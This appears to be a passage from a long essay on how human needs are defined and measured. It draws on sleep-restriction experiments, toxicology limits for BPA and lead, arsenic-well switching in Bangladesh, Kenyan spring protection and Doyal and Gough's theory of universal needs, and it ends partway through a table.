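Even if the migrants were fully informed, they still needed food, and a minimum standard can guarantee enough of it without prescribing rice or wheat, which is how theorists of need often answer cultural differences. The choice of food matters in practice. People in much of Africa greatly prefer white maize, but much of the food aid sent there is yellow. Atkin suggests that vouchers might work better because people could choose for themselves.

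Even with vouchers, a government must decide how much money people should get. If it bases the amount on the cheapest adequate local diet, migrants with expensive tastes will get too few calories unless they change what they eat. Atkin estimates that losing 1.6% of calories is equivalent to a 2.5% cut in the food budget. At that rate, the couples who lost 7.2% of their calories would need roughly 11% more money to make up the difference. Physiologists can estimate how many calories those couples are missing, but that doesn't settle whether their neighbours should pay for them to keep eating wheat.

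## How much sleep people need and how much they think they need

People who are short of sleep usually feel tired, which can help them notice and correct the shortage in a way they could not with vitamin C. But in experiments, people's attention can keep getting worse after their sleepiness levels off. Researchers also find it hard to say how many hours are enough, because the amount seems to vary between people and perhaps between countries.

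### Three ways to estimate a requirement

Researchers can estimate how much sleep people need by restricting their sleep and measuring the harm. Because the researchers assign how long each person sleeps, these experiments can show that lost sleep causes harm. But the estimate depends on which harm they measure, and they can't keep volunteers short of sleep for decades to measure the effect on their hearts.

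One way to estimate how much sleep people need is to let them sleep as long as they like. They may arrive tired and sleep longer at first, so researchers wait until the amount they sleep levels off. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) cites a study of this kind to support an average need of about eight hours. But such a study measures how long people sleep when they have nothing else to do, which could be more than they need, just as people eat more salt than they need. The sleep researcher Horne argued that the brain requires only the first part of a night's sleep and that the rest merely "fills the tedious hours of darkness until sunrise". He first put the required part at four to five hours, then raised it to six when experiments showed that people did badly on less.

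The third way is to compare the health of people who sleep different amounts. In Kripke and colleagues' survey of more than 1.1 million Americans, people who said they slept between 6.5 and 7.4 hours had the lowest risk of dying. Those who reported 7.5 to 8.4 hours, the most common answer, had a higher risk.

Eight-hour sleepers would not necessarily live longer if they slept less. Illness can make people sleep more or keep them awake, and it can also kill them, so both short and long sleep could look dangerous even if sleep itself made no difference. Researchers can adjust for the illnesses they know about, but not for undiagnosed ones. They also have to rely on people's own estimates of how long they sleep, which can be badly wrong.

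### Fourteen short nights

In 2003, Van Dongen, Dinges and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known experiment on short sleep. The 35 healthy adults in it first spent three ordinary nights with eight hours in bed. For the next 14 nights, 13 of them were randomly assigned to four hours in bed, 13 to six and nine to eight. All of them lived in the laboratory, got up at 7:30 and could not nap or drink coffee.

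Every two hours during the day, the participants took a set of tests. The main test lasted ten minutes, and they had to respond as fast as possible whenever a signal appeared. A response that took more than half a second counted as a lapse. For comparison, another 13 people stayed awake for 88 hours.

In the four-hour and six-hour groups, lapses increased almost in a straight line throughout the two weeks. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling company, reports that by the end the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night of sleep. The four-hour group lapsed as often as people who had missed two nights. The eight-hour group got only slightly worse, if at all.

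The volunteers also rated how sleepy they felt, and these ratings soon began to level off. Over the two weeks they rose by about one point on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale, compared with more than two points after three days without sleep. Ratings did not rise detectably faster in the four-hour group than in the six-hour group, although the four-hour group's attention was deteriorating faster.

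The volunteers' ratings correctly showed that they were sleepier than before. But someone who compared only the ratings would have concluded that four hours of sleep was about as good as six, and that the second week did little further harm. The volunteers' sleepiness misled them about how much sleep they needed, unlike Al's thirst in McLeod's example, which misled him about whether he needed a drink at all.

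Some physical measurements would have been just as misleading. The researchers recorded the volunteers' waking brain waves and found no difference between the groups in theta, a slow rhythm that normally strengthens as the pressure to sleep builds. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* also found little sign that this pressure accumulated across short nights. Someone relying on these signals might think the body had adapted. Measuring the body is therefore not always better than asking, and in this experiment the useful measurement was how well people performed.

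The experiment had only 48 volunteers, of whom just six were women, and nobody had to work or look after children. A half-second lapse can be serious for a lorry driver but hardly matters to someone reading in an armchair, so deciding how many lapses are too many requires a judgement about what people have to do during the day.

### Whether the results hold up

In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky et al., 2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. The three-hour group's performance got steadily worse. The five- and seven-hour groups also slowed down, but then seemed to stabilise at a lower level, and they had not fully recovered after three nights of eight hours in bed. The nine-hour group's performance did not change.

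It is unclear why the five-hour group stabilised here while Van Dongen's six-hour group kept getting worse. A week may be too short to tell. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared people who had five hours with people who had six and a half. Lapses rose at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate of increase more than doubled in the five-hour group and stayed about the same in the other, so neither group showed signs of getting used to short nights.

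Felt sleepiness has also levelled off in other research, though less consistently. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, healthy young men rated their sleepiness at 3.2 before a week of short nights, 4.7 after four nights and still 4.7 after seven. Their ratings rose clearly in the morning but not significantly in the evening. This may be because the body's daily rhythm promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005). If so, people may feel most awake when they are deciding whether to go to bed.

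Other results are less clear. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares several experiments and finds that sleepiness often jumps after the first short night and then rises modestly, but in one experiment it built up strongly from the second night. In the field study *Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, average sleepiness scores rose on each of three days. Those averages include scores after normal nights, so short sleep may not explain the whole increase. Judging by the young men's ratings, three days is probably too short to see a plateau anyway.

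People don't completely stop noticing sleep loss after a few days. Their sleepiness ratings rise, but in Van Dongen's experiment the ratings could not be used to tell a bad sleep schedule from a worse one.

### Why an average of eight hours is not much help

Van Dongen and colleagues used their results to estimate how much sleep people need. They assumed that every hour of lost sleep does the same damage to a given person, so that after $D$ days:

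$$\text{impairment} = v\,(nD - T)$$

Here $n$ is the person's daily need, $T$ is the total time they have slept since the short nights began, and $v$ is how many extra lapses each lost hour causes. Someone who needs 8.2 hours but gets 5.5, roughly what the six-hour group slept, will be 38 hours short after two weeks.

The estimated need averaged 8.2 hours, with a standard deviation of 2.6. When the researchers let $n$ and $v$ differ between people, the formula explained 83% of the variation in lapses, compared with 22% when everyone had the same values. Some improvement was inevitable, because giving each person separate values makes the formula fit the results better. But the difference is large enough to suggest that people's needs, or their reactions to sleep loss, vary a great deal.

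The 8.2-hour figure may not be accurate. People in the eight-hour group slept for only 84% of their time in bed, or about 6.7 hours a night. If they needed 8.2 hours on average, they should have been 21 hours short of sleep by the end, more than half the six-hour group's shortfall, yet their attention hardly declined.

The standard deviation is even harder to believe. It implies that about one person in six needs more than 10.8 hours of sleep a night, if needs follow a bell curve. The formula for recommended nutrient intakes would then recommend 13.4 hours. The true spread is probably smaller, because spread is hard to estimate from a few dozen people. But even a much smaller spread would make eight hours too much for some people and too little for others.

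People also differ in how well they cope with the same loss of sleep. Van Dongen and colleagues kept 15 people awake for 36 hours on two occasions, two to four weeks apart. Those who did badly the first time usually did badly the second time, and stable differences between people accounted for 79 to 96% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. Some of these differences may come from ordinary ability, since someone who is quick at a test when rested will probably be quicker than others when tired. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) also reports stable differences among 21 adults who each went without sleep three times.

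### Sleep without electric light

The evidence mostly contradicts the common suspicion that modern life has cut sleep short, and that people without electricity or office hours would show how much we naturally need. *Are humans facing a sleep epidemic or enlightenment?*, a comparison of many societies, estimates that people in industrial societies sleep about 45 minutes longer than people in non-industrial ones, and spend more of their time in bed asleep. Among foragers, average sleep ranges from 6.2 hours in a Hadza community to 7 hours in a San community, according to *Gender differences in BaYaka forager sleep-wake patterns in forest and village contexts*.

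In 2015, Gandhi Yetish and colleagues used wrist monitors, which infer sleep from movement, to study sleep in three non-industrial societies. *Shining evolutionary light on human sleep and sleep disorders* discusses what appears to be this study, which found that people slept in one block at night and rarely napped. The review disputes that wrist monitors can show this reliably. It also notes that the times people fell asleep varied considerably, which suggests that human sleep is flexible.

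Electricity does not always shorten sleep either. *Comparison between an African town and a neighbouring village* found that townspeople slept later than villagers, but not less.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that everybody slept eight or nine hours before the light bulb, but weaker evidence that six or seven hours is enough. Foragers may wake because they are cold or a baby is crying, and might sleep longer in a quiet bedroom. To find out whether they need more sleep, researchers would have to test how well foragers function after sleeping longer.

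### Sleep and health in twenty countries

Ou, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked in *Healthy sleep durations appear to vary across cultures* whether people in countries that sleep less have worse health. They combined 14 earlier comparisons covering 71 countries. After adjusting for differences such as wealth and nutrition, they found that countries with shorter sleep did not have more heart disease or diabetes, or lower life expectancy. These countries had less obesity, although within countries short sleepers tend to be heavier.

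They then surveyed 4,933 people in 20 countries about the previous night's sleep and their health. Average sleep was longest in France, at 7 hours 52 minutes, and shortest in Japan, at 6 hours 18 minutes. Within countries, people who slept longer reported better health up to a turning point, which differed from country to country, and worse health beyond it. People also reported better health if they had slept close to the amount they thought their culture considered ideal.

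UBC's *What's a healthy amount of sleep?* (2025) quotes Steven Heine, the senior author, as concluding that "there is no one-size-fits-all amount of sleep that works for everyone". He is probably right, but this survey is not the best evidence for it. The turning points are imprecise, as Ou and colleagues acknowledge, because the survey had about 250 people per country. The samples were not representative, and both sleep and health were self-reported. Illness also complicates the results, because people in poor health may be unable to sleep as long as their neighbours think they should.

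The study doesn't show that Japanese people need less sleep than French people. Countries with shorter sleep did tend to have lower turning points, but the correlation was only 0.30, which could easily be chance with 20 countries. The turning point was also above the average night's sleep in every country, so taken at face value, the turning points would mean that people in all 20 countries were sleeping too little.

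Ou and colleagues suggest that the result about cultural ideals may arise because people suffer from being out of step with those around them, for example if they worry about being late for work. If so, part of the harm from sleeping six hours or nine depends on local schedules and other people's expectations, and measuring one person's body would not reveal that. But the effect was small, and the survey cannot show that fitting in caused it.

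### People who are born to sleep less

A few people seem to do well on much less sleep than average. Live Science's *Rare genetic mutation lets some people thrive on just 4 hours* says that natural short sleepers need about four to six hours and tend to feel worse if they sleep longer. *Total Wake*, a review, describes families in which this trait occurs with a rare variant of a single gene. Mice given one of these variants, in the gene ADRB1, slept about 55 minutes less a day.

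*The SIK3-N783Y mutation is associated with the human natural short sleep trait* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2025) added a fifth gene to the list. Mice with the mutation slept about half an hour less than other mice. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers found the mutation in a healthy 70-year-old woman who said she needed only three hours a night. However, a wrist monitor recorded an average of 6.3 hours a night, as Gizmodo also reports. She had underestimated her sleep by more than three hours, and her average was about the same as that of the Hadza community or of the Japanese people in Ou's survey.

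If such variants reliably reduced the need for sleep, a genetic test could replace both asking people how much sleep they need and watching how much they get. Weedon, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants*, tested this for the earlier genes, mostly using the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. The 69 people they found with the ADRB1 variant reported sleeping 7.1 hours on average, compared with 7.2 hours for people without it. Fifteen of the 69 had worn a monitor, and all of them averaged more than six hours. Carriers of the other short-sleep variants also slept for ordinary lengths of time.

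The variants may shorten sleep only in combination with other genes that run in the same families, or some of them may have no effect on human sleep. Carriers might also stay in bed out of habit or because their partner does, though analysing weekends and weekdays separately made no difference to the results. Weedon and colleagues did not test the SIK3 variant, and the evidence for it is limited to one woman and some mice. Natural short sleepers may well exist, but nobody can yet reliably identify them from their DNA.

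Natural short sleepers can't be identified just by asking. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that many people who call themselves short sleepers can keep going for a while but eventually become short of sleep, and typically sleep longer at weekends. Their weekend sleep is therefore better evidence of how much they need than what they say about themselves. An app that learned someone's bedtime only from working days could easily misclassify a tired person as a natural short sleeper.

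### Giving up sleep on purpose

Everyone sleeps, and in these experiments people who had no sleep, or only three or four hours a night, soon did worse. A genetic short sleeper might last longer on little sleep, but there is no good evidence that anyone can do without it. So sleep is a need by almost any definition. We can predict with great confidence that someone who has been awake for three days will want to sleep, but we can't be as confident that someone who has slept six hours will want two more.

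Many people sleep too little because they want the time for something else. A nurse may take extra shifts to pay off a debt, a father may get up three times a night to feed a baby, and a student may stay at a party until four because she is enjoying it. They all know they will be tired. If we told them they needed eight hours, they could agree and do the same thing again, just as Griffin's scholars could agree that they needed exercise and still choose the library.

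They may not know how much the lack of sleep impairs them. The nurse might reasonably assume that the first few days were the worst and that she has since got used to sleeping less, because that is how it feels. Van Dongen's results suggest that she could be wrong. Showing her how her reaction times had changed might persuade her to take the bus home instead of driving, or to give up one shift a week. She might also change nothing, because she still has to pay the debt. Either way, her choice would be more informed, though the patients and other drivers who bear some of the risk have not agreed to it.

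A minimum standard for sleep would work better if it guaranteed time and a suitable place to sleep, rather than a number of hours asleep. People would need somewhere quiet, safe and not too hot to lie down, and enough time off between shifts. With a ten-hour break, a nurse who travels an hour each way has eight hours left to eat, wash, see her family and sleep. Someone who needs only six hours of sleep could get up early and lose nothing, so it makes sense to allow enough time for people who need more than average. However, employers would have to schedule around the extra time, and somebody else would have to feed the baby.

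## Lead, arsenic and unsafe water: harms people cannot sense

People who are short of sleep feel tired, even if they misjudge how badly it affects them, but people cannot taste or smell arsenic in well water, and the cancers it causes can take 20 years or more to appear. Asking people whether their water is safe or watching which well they use therefore tells us very little. Someone else has to test the water and decide how much arsenic is too much, but once people have the result, they can choose what to do about it. Researchers in Bangladesh and Kenya have studied how much effort people will make to get safer water.

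### How toxicologists set a safe dose

Toxicologists often begin with animals, since they can't deliberately poison people. They give groups of animals different daily doses and look for the highest dose at which they see no harm. Alternatively, they fit a curve to the results and estimate the benchmark dose, which causes some chosen amount of harm, then use the low end of the estimate to be cautious. Either way, they divide the result by safety factors. The traditional ones are 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others:

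$$\text{safe daily dose} = \frac{\text{starting dose from animals}}{10 \times 10}$$

Suppose rats stay healthy on 5 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day but develop liver damage on 15. The safe dose for people would be set at a hundredth of the healthy dose, which is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, or 3.5 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. If the researchers had also tested 10 milligrams and seen no damage, the safe dose would have been twice as high. A benchmark dose depends less on which doses were tested, but as with vitamin C, someone still has to choose which harm to look for and how much of it to allow.

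### Two limits for bisphenol A

That choice can make an enormous difference. Manufacturers have long used bisphenol A (BPA) in plastic food containers and can linings. In 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. In 2023, EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* lowered the limit by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms.

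EFSA based the new limit on a study of mice exposed to BPA during pregnancy, which found more Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. It chose a 40% rise in these cells as its benchmark and estimated that the equivalent dose in people could be as low as 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day. It then divided this dose by 50, the product of 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences between people, and 2 because other harms might begin at even lower doses. This gave 0.16 nanograms per kilogram a day, which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

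Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) prefers a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. It based this limit on reduced sperm counts in adult rats, and argues that a rise in Th17 cells does not predict illness in people. It also criticises EFSA for considering, with a few exceptions, only studies from 2013 to 2018. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also disagreed with EFSA. In a joint report, EFSA and EMA (2023) list their disagreements, including whether a change in immune cells is enough or whether regulators need evidence of a disease such as asthma.

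According to an estimate from 2015, adults took in about 200 to 1,100 nanograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day. These intakes are at least a thousand times EFSA's new limit, and only the lowest would meet the German one. COT (2026), the British government's advisory committee on toxicity, notes that average consumers of every age would exceed EFSA's limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

EFSA's limit on BPA is safer if the immune change leads to illness. If it doesn't, manufacturers will have replaced BPA for little benefit, perhaps with something less well studied. The European Commission chose caution and banned BPA in food-contact materials in December 2024. Shoppers can't judge the toxicology, but they could reasonably have views on how much to pay to avoid a possible harm.

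### Why lead has no safe dose

Dividing by safety factors makes sense only if a small enough dose does no harm. Nobody has found such a dose for lead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says that even low levels of lead in the blood can reduce a child's ability to learn and pay attention, and that many exposed children have no obvious symptoms.

The CDC's reference value for lead in children's blood has been 3.5 micrograms per decilitre since October 2021. This is the level that 2.5% of American children aged one to five reach or exceed, not a safe limit. If every child's blood lead doubled, a reference value calculated in the same way would double too.

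Construction workers can bring lead dust home without realising it, and their families may not suspect any exposure. *Testing a lead take-home intervention in the homes of lead-exposed construction workers* (Peters, 2026) describes a pilot study of nine households in the Boston area. Two children had blood lead above 3.5, and the highest level was 27.1.

The best-known evidence on intelligence comes from Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*. They combined seven studies that had followed a total of 1,333 children, and compared the children's blood lead with their IQ. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the quality of the home environment and birth weight. Their results are close to the following formula, where $B_1$ is a lower blood lead level and $B_2$ a higher one:

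$$\text{IQ points lost} \approx 2.7 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{B_2}{B_1}\right)$$

A rise in a child's blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre is associated with a loss of about four IQ points. A rise from 10 to 20 is associated with a loss of about two more, and a rise from 20 to 30 with about one more. The same increase in lead therefore seems to do the most damage to children with low blood lead. *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology*, which used the same data, found that a curve of this shape fits better than a straight line.

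A logarithmic curve never becomes flat, so the absence of a safe level is built into the formula and can't be proved by it. Comparing children who all have low exposure is a better test. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes a study of more than 4,000 children in which those with more lead in their blood did worse in maths and reading, even among children with less than 5 micrograms per decilitre.

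The size of the effect is less certain. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that Lanphear's team had several measures of each child's exposure and focused on the one most strongly associated with IQ. That association might partly reflect differences in parents and homes that the adjustments had missed. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, who originally included Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure had the strongest association. Agreeing in advance protects against choosing a convenient result afterwards, but a rule that selects the strongest association still tends to exaggerate it.

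Hardly any parent would choose to lose a child's IQ points to lead. But lead has no known safe dose, so toxicologists can't justify any limit above zero on health grounds alone. Reaching zero would mean replacing old pipes, stripping old paint and cleaning up soil. How quickly to do this and who should pay depend on what else people want to spend the money on.

### Red wells and green wells

Bangladesh's arsenic problem began with an effort to protect people from another invisible danger, the germs in their drinking water. Until the 1970s, most people there drank from ponds, and many infants died of water-borne disease. Health agencies promoted tube wells, which draw cleaner water from underground, and by 1990 more than 90% of the population relied on groundwater. Nobody knew at the time that much of it contained natural arsenic. The planners were right that people needed water free of germs,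 but the wells exposed millions to arsenic.

A government programme later tested almost five million wells. Workers painted a well red if its water had more than 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the national limit, and green if it had less. *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication* (Bennear, Tarozzi and colleagues, 2012) reports that 35 million people had been drinking water above this limit, which is five times the World Health Organization's guideline. The paper cites an estimate that drinking water with more than 150 micrograms per litre almost doubled the risk of death, compared with water containing 10 or less.

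Chen, van Geen and colleagues followed 11,746 adults in Araihazar, near Dhaka (*Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts*, 2007). Interviewers told each person how much arsenic was in their well and how it could harm their health. In much of the area, the team also labelled the wells and taught villagers about arsenic with songs and skits. Two years later, 58% of people with unsafe wells had switched wells, compared with 17% of those with safe ones. Most who left unsafe wells cited the arsenic, while most who left safe wells cited convenience.

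People might have falsely reported switching wells to please the interviewer, so the researchers also measured arsenic in their urine. It fell by almost half in people who moved to a safe well and hardly changed in people who stayed at an unsafe one. But only 27% of those with unsafe wells had moved to a well that was known to be safe. Another 23% had moved to a well the team had not tested at the start, and the arsenic levels in their urine suggested many of these wells were unsafe too.

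*Can information alone change behavior?* (2006) found that households that changed wells spent 15 times as long fetching water as before, though many had probably started with a pump in their own yard. It estimated that learning their well was unsafe raised households' chance of switching within a year by 37 percentage points. The information probably caused this increase, because arsenic levels depend on local geology and were unrelated to how rich or educated a household was.

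The response varied with how people learned about the arsenic. The table adds results from *A cluster-based randomized controlled trial promoting community participation in arsenic mitigation efforts* and *Evolution of households’ responses to the groundwater arsenic crisis in Bangladesh* (Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues, 2013).

| How people learned that their well was unsafe | Share who left it |
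|---|---|
| Researchers' visits, often with labels and village education | 58% |
| Education and testing by a local or visiting tester | 53% |
| Government test, followed up until 2008 | 41% |
| UNICEF testing in other parts of the country | 38% |
| Government test without extra education, near the researchers' area | 27% |

### Why many people stayed at unsafe wells

Distance was one reason people did not switch to safe wells. In Chen's study, people who lived within 50 metres of a safe well were about four times as likely to switch to one as people who lived at least 100 metres away. But among the 1,557 households that Balasubramanya and colleagues followed, those with unsafe wells were on average only 46 metres from a safe one. The safe well usually belonged to a neighbour, and asking for water every day may have been harder than walking to get it, because the neighbour might have resented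 the extra wear on the pump or the loss of privacy.

The evidence on poverty is mixed. Households with brick walls, a sign of wealth, were more likely to switch to a safe well, but reported income made no clear difference. People with at least ten years of schooling were also more likely to switch than people with less than five.

By 2008 the paint had mostly worn off, and 22% of households no longer correctly recalled whether their well was safe. Among these households, 26% of those with safe wells switched between 2005 and 2008, compared with 11% of those with unsafe ones. People may sometimes have misremembered because it suited them. Of those who had stayed at an unsafe well, 14% later said it was safe, compared with 2% of those who had left, but after adjusting for other differences, Balasubramanya and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for this gap.

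Most households that stopped using an unsafe well kept to their decision. Among households that consistently remembered what they had done, none that had left an unsafe well by 2005 had returned to it by 2008, and 17% of those that had at first kept using theirs switched later. This looks much more like an informed preference than a brief scare.

More complete information did not help in the form that Bennear and colleagues tested. In 43 villages, they told people how much arsenic was in their well and whether it exceeded the national limit. In a random selection of these villages, they added that less arsenic is always better, even when comparing two wells on the same side of the limit. This is true and could matter a great deal, since moving from 400 to 200 micrograms per litre reduces the risk far more than moving from 60 to 30. But the rate of switching wells was six to seven percentage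 points lower in the villages that heard the longer message. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the longer message increased switching by more than two points. People may find a simple limit easier to act on, even when the risk rises gradually.

According to *Well‐Switching to Reduce Arsenic Exposure in Bangladesh*, demand for arsenic tests falls rapidly at any price that could keep a commercial testing service in business. Yet many villagers changed wells when they got the result for free, so sales of tests alone would understate how much they cared about arsenic.

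### How far Kenyans walk for cleaner water

*Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) measured both the health benefit of cleaner water in western Kenya and what people would give up for it. A charity was protecting natural springs by sealing them in concrete, so that water flowed from a pipe instead of collecting in a pool where people dipped their buckets. The charity could not protect all the springs at once, so it chose at random which to do first. The study compared 1,354 households that used 184 of these springs.

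Protecting the spring cut faecal bacteria by 66% at the source but by only 24% in people's homes, because water picks up germs again on the way home and in storage. Even so, the share of young children with diarrhoea in the past week fell from 19% to about 14%, or about three fewer cases a year for the average household.

Most families could choose between several water sources, so the researchers could see how much further they would walk to reach a protected one. In their model, the benefit that household $i$ gets from a trip to source $j$ is:

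$$u_{ij} = \beta T_j + Z_j - C D_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

$T_j$ is 1 if the source is protected and 0 if not, $Z_j$ covers its other attractions, $D_{ij}$ is the round-trip walk in minutes, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the trip, such as the weather. Dividing $\beta$ by $C$ gives the number of extra minutes people will walk for protection. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is 0.51 and $C$ is 0.145, after a correction for errors in reported walking times. People would therefore walk about 3.5 minutes more per trip. In a version that lets households differ, the average is 32 eight-hour working days of extra walking a year.

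The researchers converted these days into money by asking some people how far they would walk and how much they would pay for protected water. The answers implied that people valued a full day of their time at only about 9 US cents. The table compares the resulting value with two estimates based on what people said.

| Source of the estimate | Value of a year's protection per household |
|---|---|
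| How far people walked | $2.96 |
| How people ranked their water sources | $4.96 |
| What people said they would pay | $17.64 |

The last figure is especially hard to trust, because people who first heard a higher price gave answers almost twice as high as those who first heard a lower one. The walking figure implies that families would give up at most $0.89 to prevent a case of child diarrhoea, and about $24 to save a year of healthy life. Health planners in poor countries often consider it worth spending $100 or $150 to do that.

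The gap depends heavily on how time is valued. If a day spent fetching water were worth a quarter of the local farm wage, the value of a healthy year would rise to $84. At the full wage, it would be more than $300, well above the planners' figures. Kremer and colleagues have good reasons for using less than the full wage, since farm work is seasonal and women and children fetch most of the water. But their walking figure relies on survey answers as well as behaviour.

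### Whether the parents were indifferent

If the gap is real, poverty could explain it. Kremer and colleagues point to a theory in which people value extra years of life much more as they grow richer. It predicts that a family in this area would value preventing a death at roughly $480 to $1,600, a range that includes their own estimate of $769 for a child's death. But households with more possessions did not walk further for protected water, perhaps because all the households were too poor for differences in wealth to matter.

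Parents may not have noticed the benefit. A fall from five bouts of diarrhoea a year to four is hard to detect in one child, and people's ratings of how clean a source was had little to do with the bacteria in it. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, cites anecdotal evidence in its summary of the study that people understood the link between dirty water and diarrhoea, but they could understand this without knowing how many cases a particular spring would prevent. An extra year of using a protected spring did not change how far people would walk, though a year may be too short to learn how much illness the spring prevents.

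Time is another explanation. Young children benefit most from clean water, but they also make a longer walk harder for whoever carries or looks after them. Families with more children under three were, if anything, slightly less willing to walk further. A mother who goes to the nearer, dirtier spring may care a great deal about her child's health but not have time for the longer walk.

These explanations are difficult to separate, so we can't conclude from the short walks that parents were indifferent. Their choices do show that counting the illnesses clean water prevents isn't enough to predict what people will give up for it. The adults who chose the spring also stood to benefit less than their children, since the study found no evidence that protecting the spring reduced diarrhoea in adults.

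Protecting a spring cost about $956, plus $32 a year for maintenance, and an average of 31 households used each one. If protection is worth $2.96 a year to each household, a spring takes about 16 years to repay its cost, ignoring interest. If a healthy year is worth $125, as Kremer and colleagues assume for a government health planner, it takes just over two years. Both calculations use the same number of cases of diarrhoea.

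## Doyal and Gough's theory of universal human needs

The Kenyan families who used the nearest spring may have wanted more time for farming, schoolwork or rest, but a family with a sick child has less time for all three. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough built a general theory on this kind of observation. They argued that some things help people pursue any aim, so we can know that everyone needs them without asking about anyone's aims. Their theory is probably the most developed attempt to base a universal minimum on facts about human beings.

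### From any aim to health and autonomy

Doyal and Gough asked which abilities a person must have to pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, restates their answer, which has roughly these steps:

1. To pursue any aim, a person has to decide what to do and then do it.
2. Doing it takes a living body that works well enough. Deciding takes a mind that can form aims and work out how to achieve them.
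3. Everyone who has aims therefore needs physical health and autonomy, which here means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it.
4. So everyone who has aims has a reason to want both.

Doyal and Gough derive a preference from what people need in order to have and pursue any preferences at all. A violinist and a boxer may want completely different lives, but tuberculosis would make it harder for either to live the life they want.

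This also answers much of Barry's objection that a need gets all its importance from some end. Doyal and Gough can accept that health is a means, because it is a means to almost any end. They define serious harm as being fundamentally disabled in pursuing one's own idea of the good, whatever that idea is. McLeod discusses a similar idea from John Rawls, who held that certain "primary goods", such as income and liberty, help people carry out any plan of life. Rawls assumed that people would rather have more of these goods than less. That can't be true of food, since people also need to avoid overeating, but McLeod accepts that access to enough food is useful whatever someone's plans are.

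People can have a reason to want something without wanting it. Gough says that people may desire things that harm them and fail to desire things they need. He and Doyal rejected Abraham Maslow's theory of needs because it described what drives people to act. Their own argument therefore does little to predict what people will choose. At best, it predicts what informed people would want if they could be healthy without giving up anything else they valued. The violinist, for example, may keep practising eight hours a day even though she knows it is ruining her wrists.

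Doyal and Gough think autonomy depends on mental capacity, an understanding of one's own culture, and opportunities to do things that matter in it. Severe mental illness can undermine autonomy in any culture. Doyal and Gough cite evidence that people with severe depression in very different cultures share symptoms such as hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy, even when they explain their condition in incompatible ways. They also describe a more demanding "critical autonomy", the ability to question the rules of one's culture and to change them or leave, which requires some political freedom.

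Biology limits what people's needs can be. As warm-blooded mammals, people need food and warmth. They also need close relationships, because human children depend on adults for many years. But a physiologist could not discover the need for autonomy by measuring a body. Doyal and Gough infer it from what people need in order to act at all, so half of their universal minimum rests on a philosophical argument.

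### Someone who wants to be a martyr

A martyr is a hard case for this argument. A woman who has decided to die for her faith needs health and autonomy until then, like anyone else. Her plan fails if cholera kills her a week early, and it may fail if a fever leaves her too confused to know what she is doing. On the day itself, though, staying alive would defeat her aim. Doyal and Gough's argument shows that she needs health while she pursues her aim, but not that she has a reason to keep it when the aim requires her to give it up.

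The martyr may know everything a physiologist could tell her and still rank dying above living, so the argument doesn't predict even her informed preference. It is less clear whether her death harms her. Doyal and Gough describe serious harm both as disablement in pursuing one's idea of the good and as impaired participation in social life, and they treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Her death achieves her idea of the good but ends her participation in social life, so she is unharmed on the first description and harmed on the second. McLeod avoids this puzzle because he doesn't tie needs to a person's aims. He points out that people can choose to go without shelter but can't choose to stop needing it, and the same is true of the martyr's need for food.

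Very few people want to be martyrs, so a planner who assumed that everyone wanted to stay alive would seldom be wrong. Aims that conflict with health in milder ways are much more common. The Sheffield volunteers risked their health for research, and a monk may fast for the good of his soul. They need some health to do these things, but perhaps not much. A monk who prays all day needs less strength than a builder. If people need health in order to pursue their aims, the minimum they need seems to vary with the aim, whereas Doyal and Gough want everyone to have the best health attainable. They could reply that people change their minds, and that good health keeps other aims open. This is a good reason to protect a child's health, but a weaker one for an elderly monk who is certain of his vocation.

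Boss raises a different problem in *Needs in political theory*. If someone's idea of the good centres on spiritual fulfilment, losing the chance of it seems to be a serious harm by Doyal and Gough's own definition. They would not call spiritual fulfilment a basic need, because not everyone needs it. But losing it is just as serious for that person even if others can do without it.

### Eleven intermediate needs

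Health and autonomy are too general to plan for directly, and the goods that provide them differ from place to place. Doyal and Gough therefore looked for properties that help to meet these basic needs in every culture. For example, rice, bread and cassava all supply calories, and houses and tents both give some protection from the weather and from disease-carrying insects. Doyal and Gough sorted such properties into eleven "intermediate needs".

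| Mainly for physical health | Mainly for autonomy |
|---|---|
| Nutritious food and clean water | Security in childhood |
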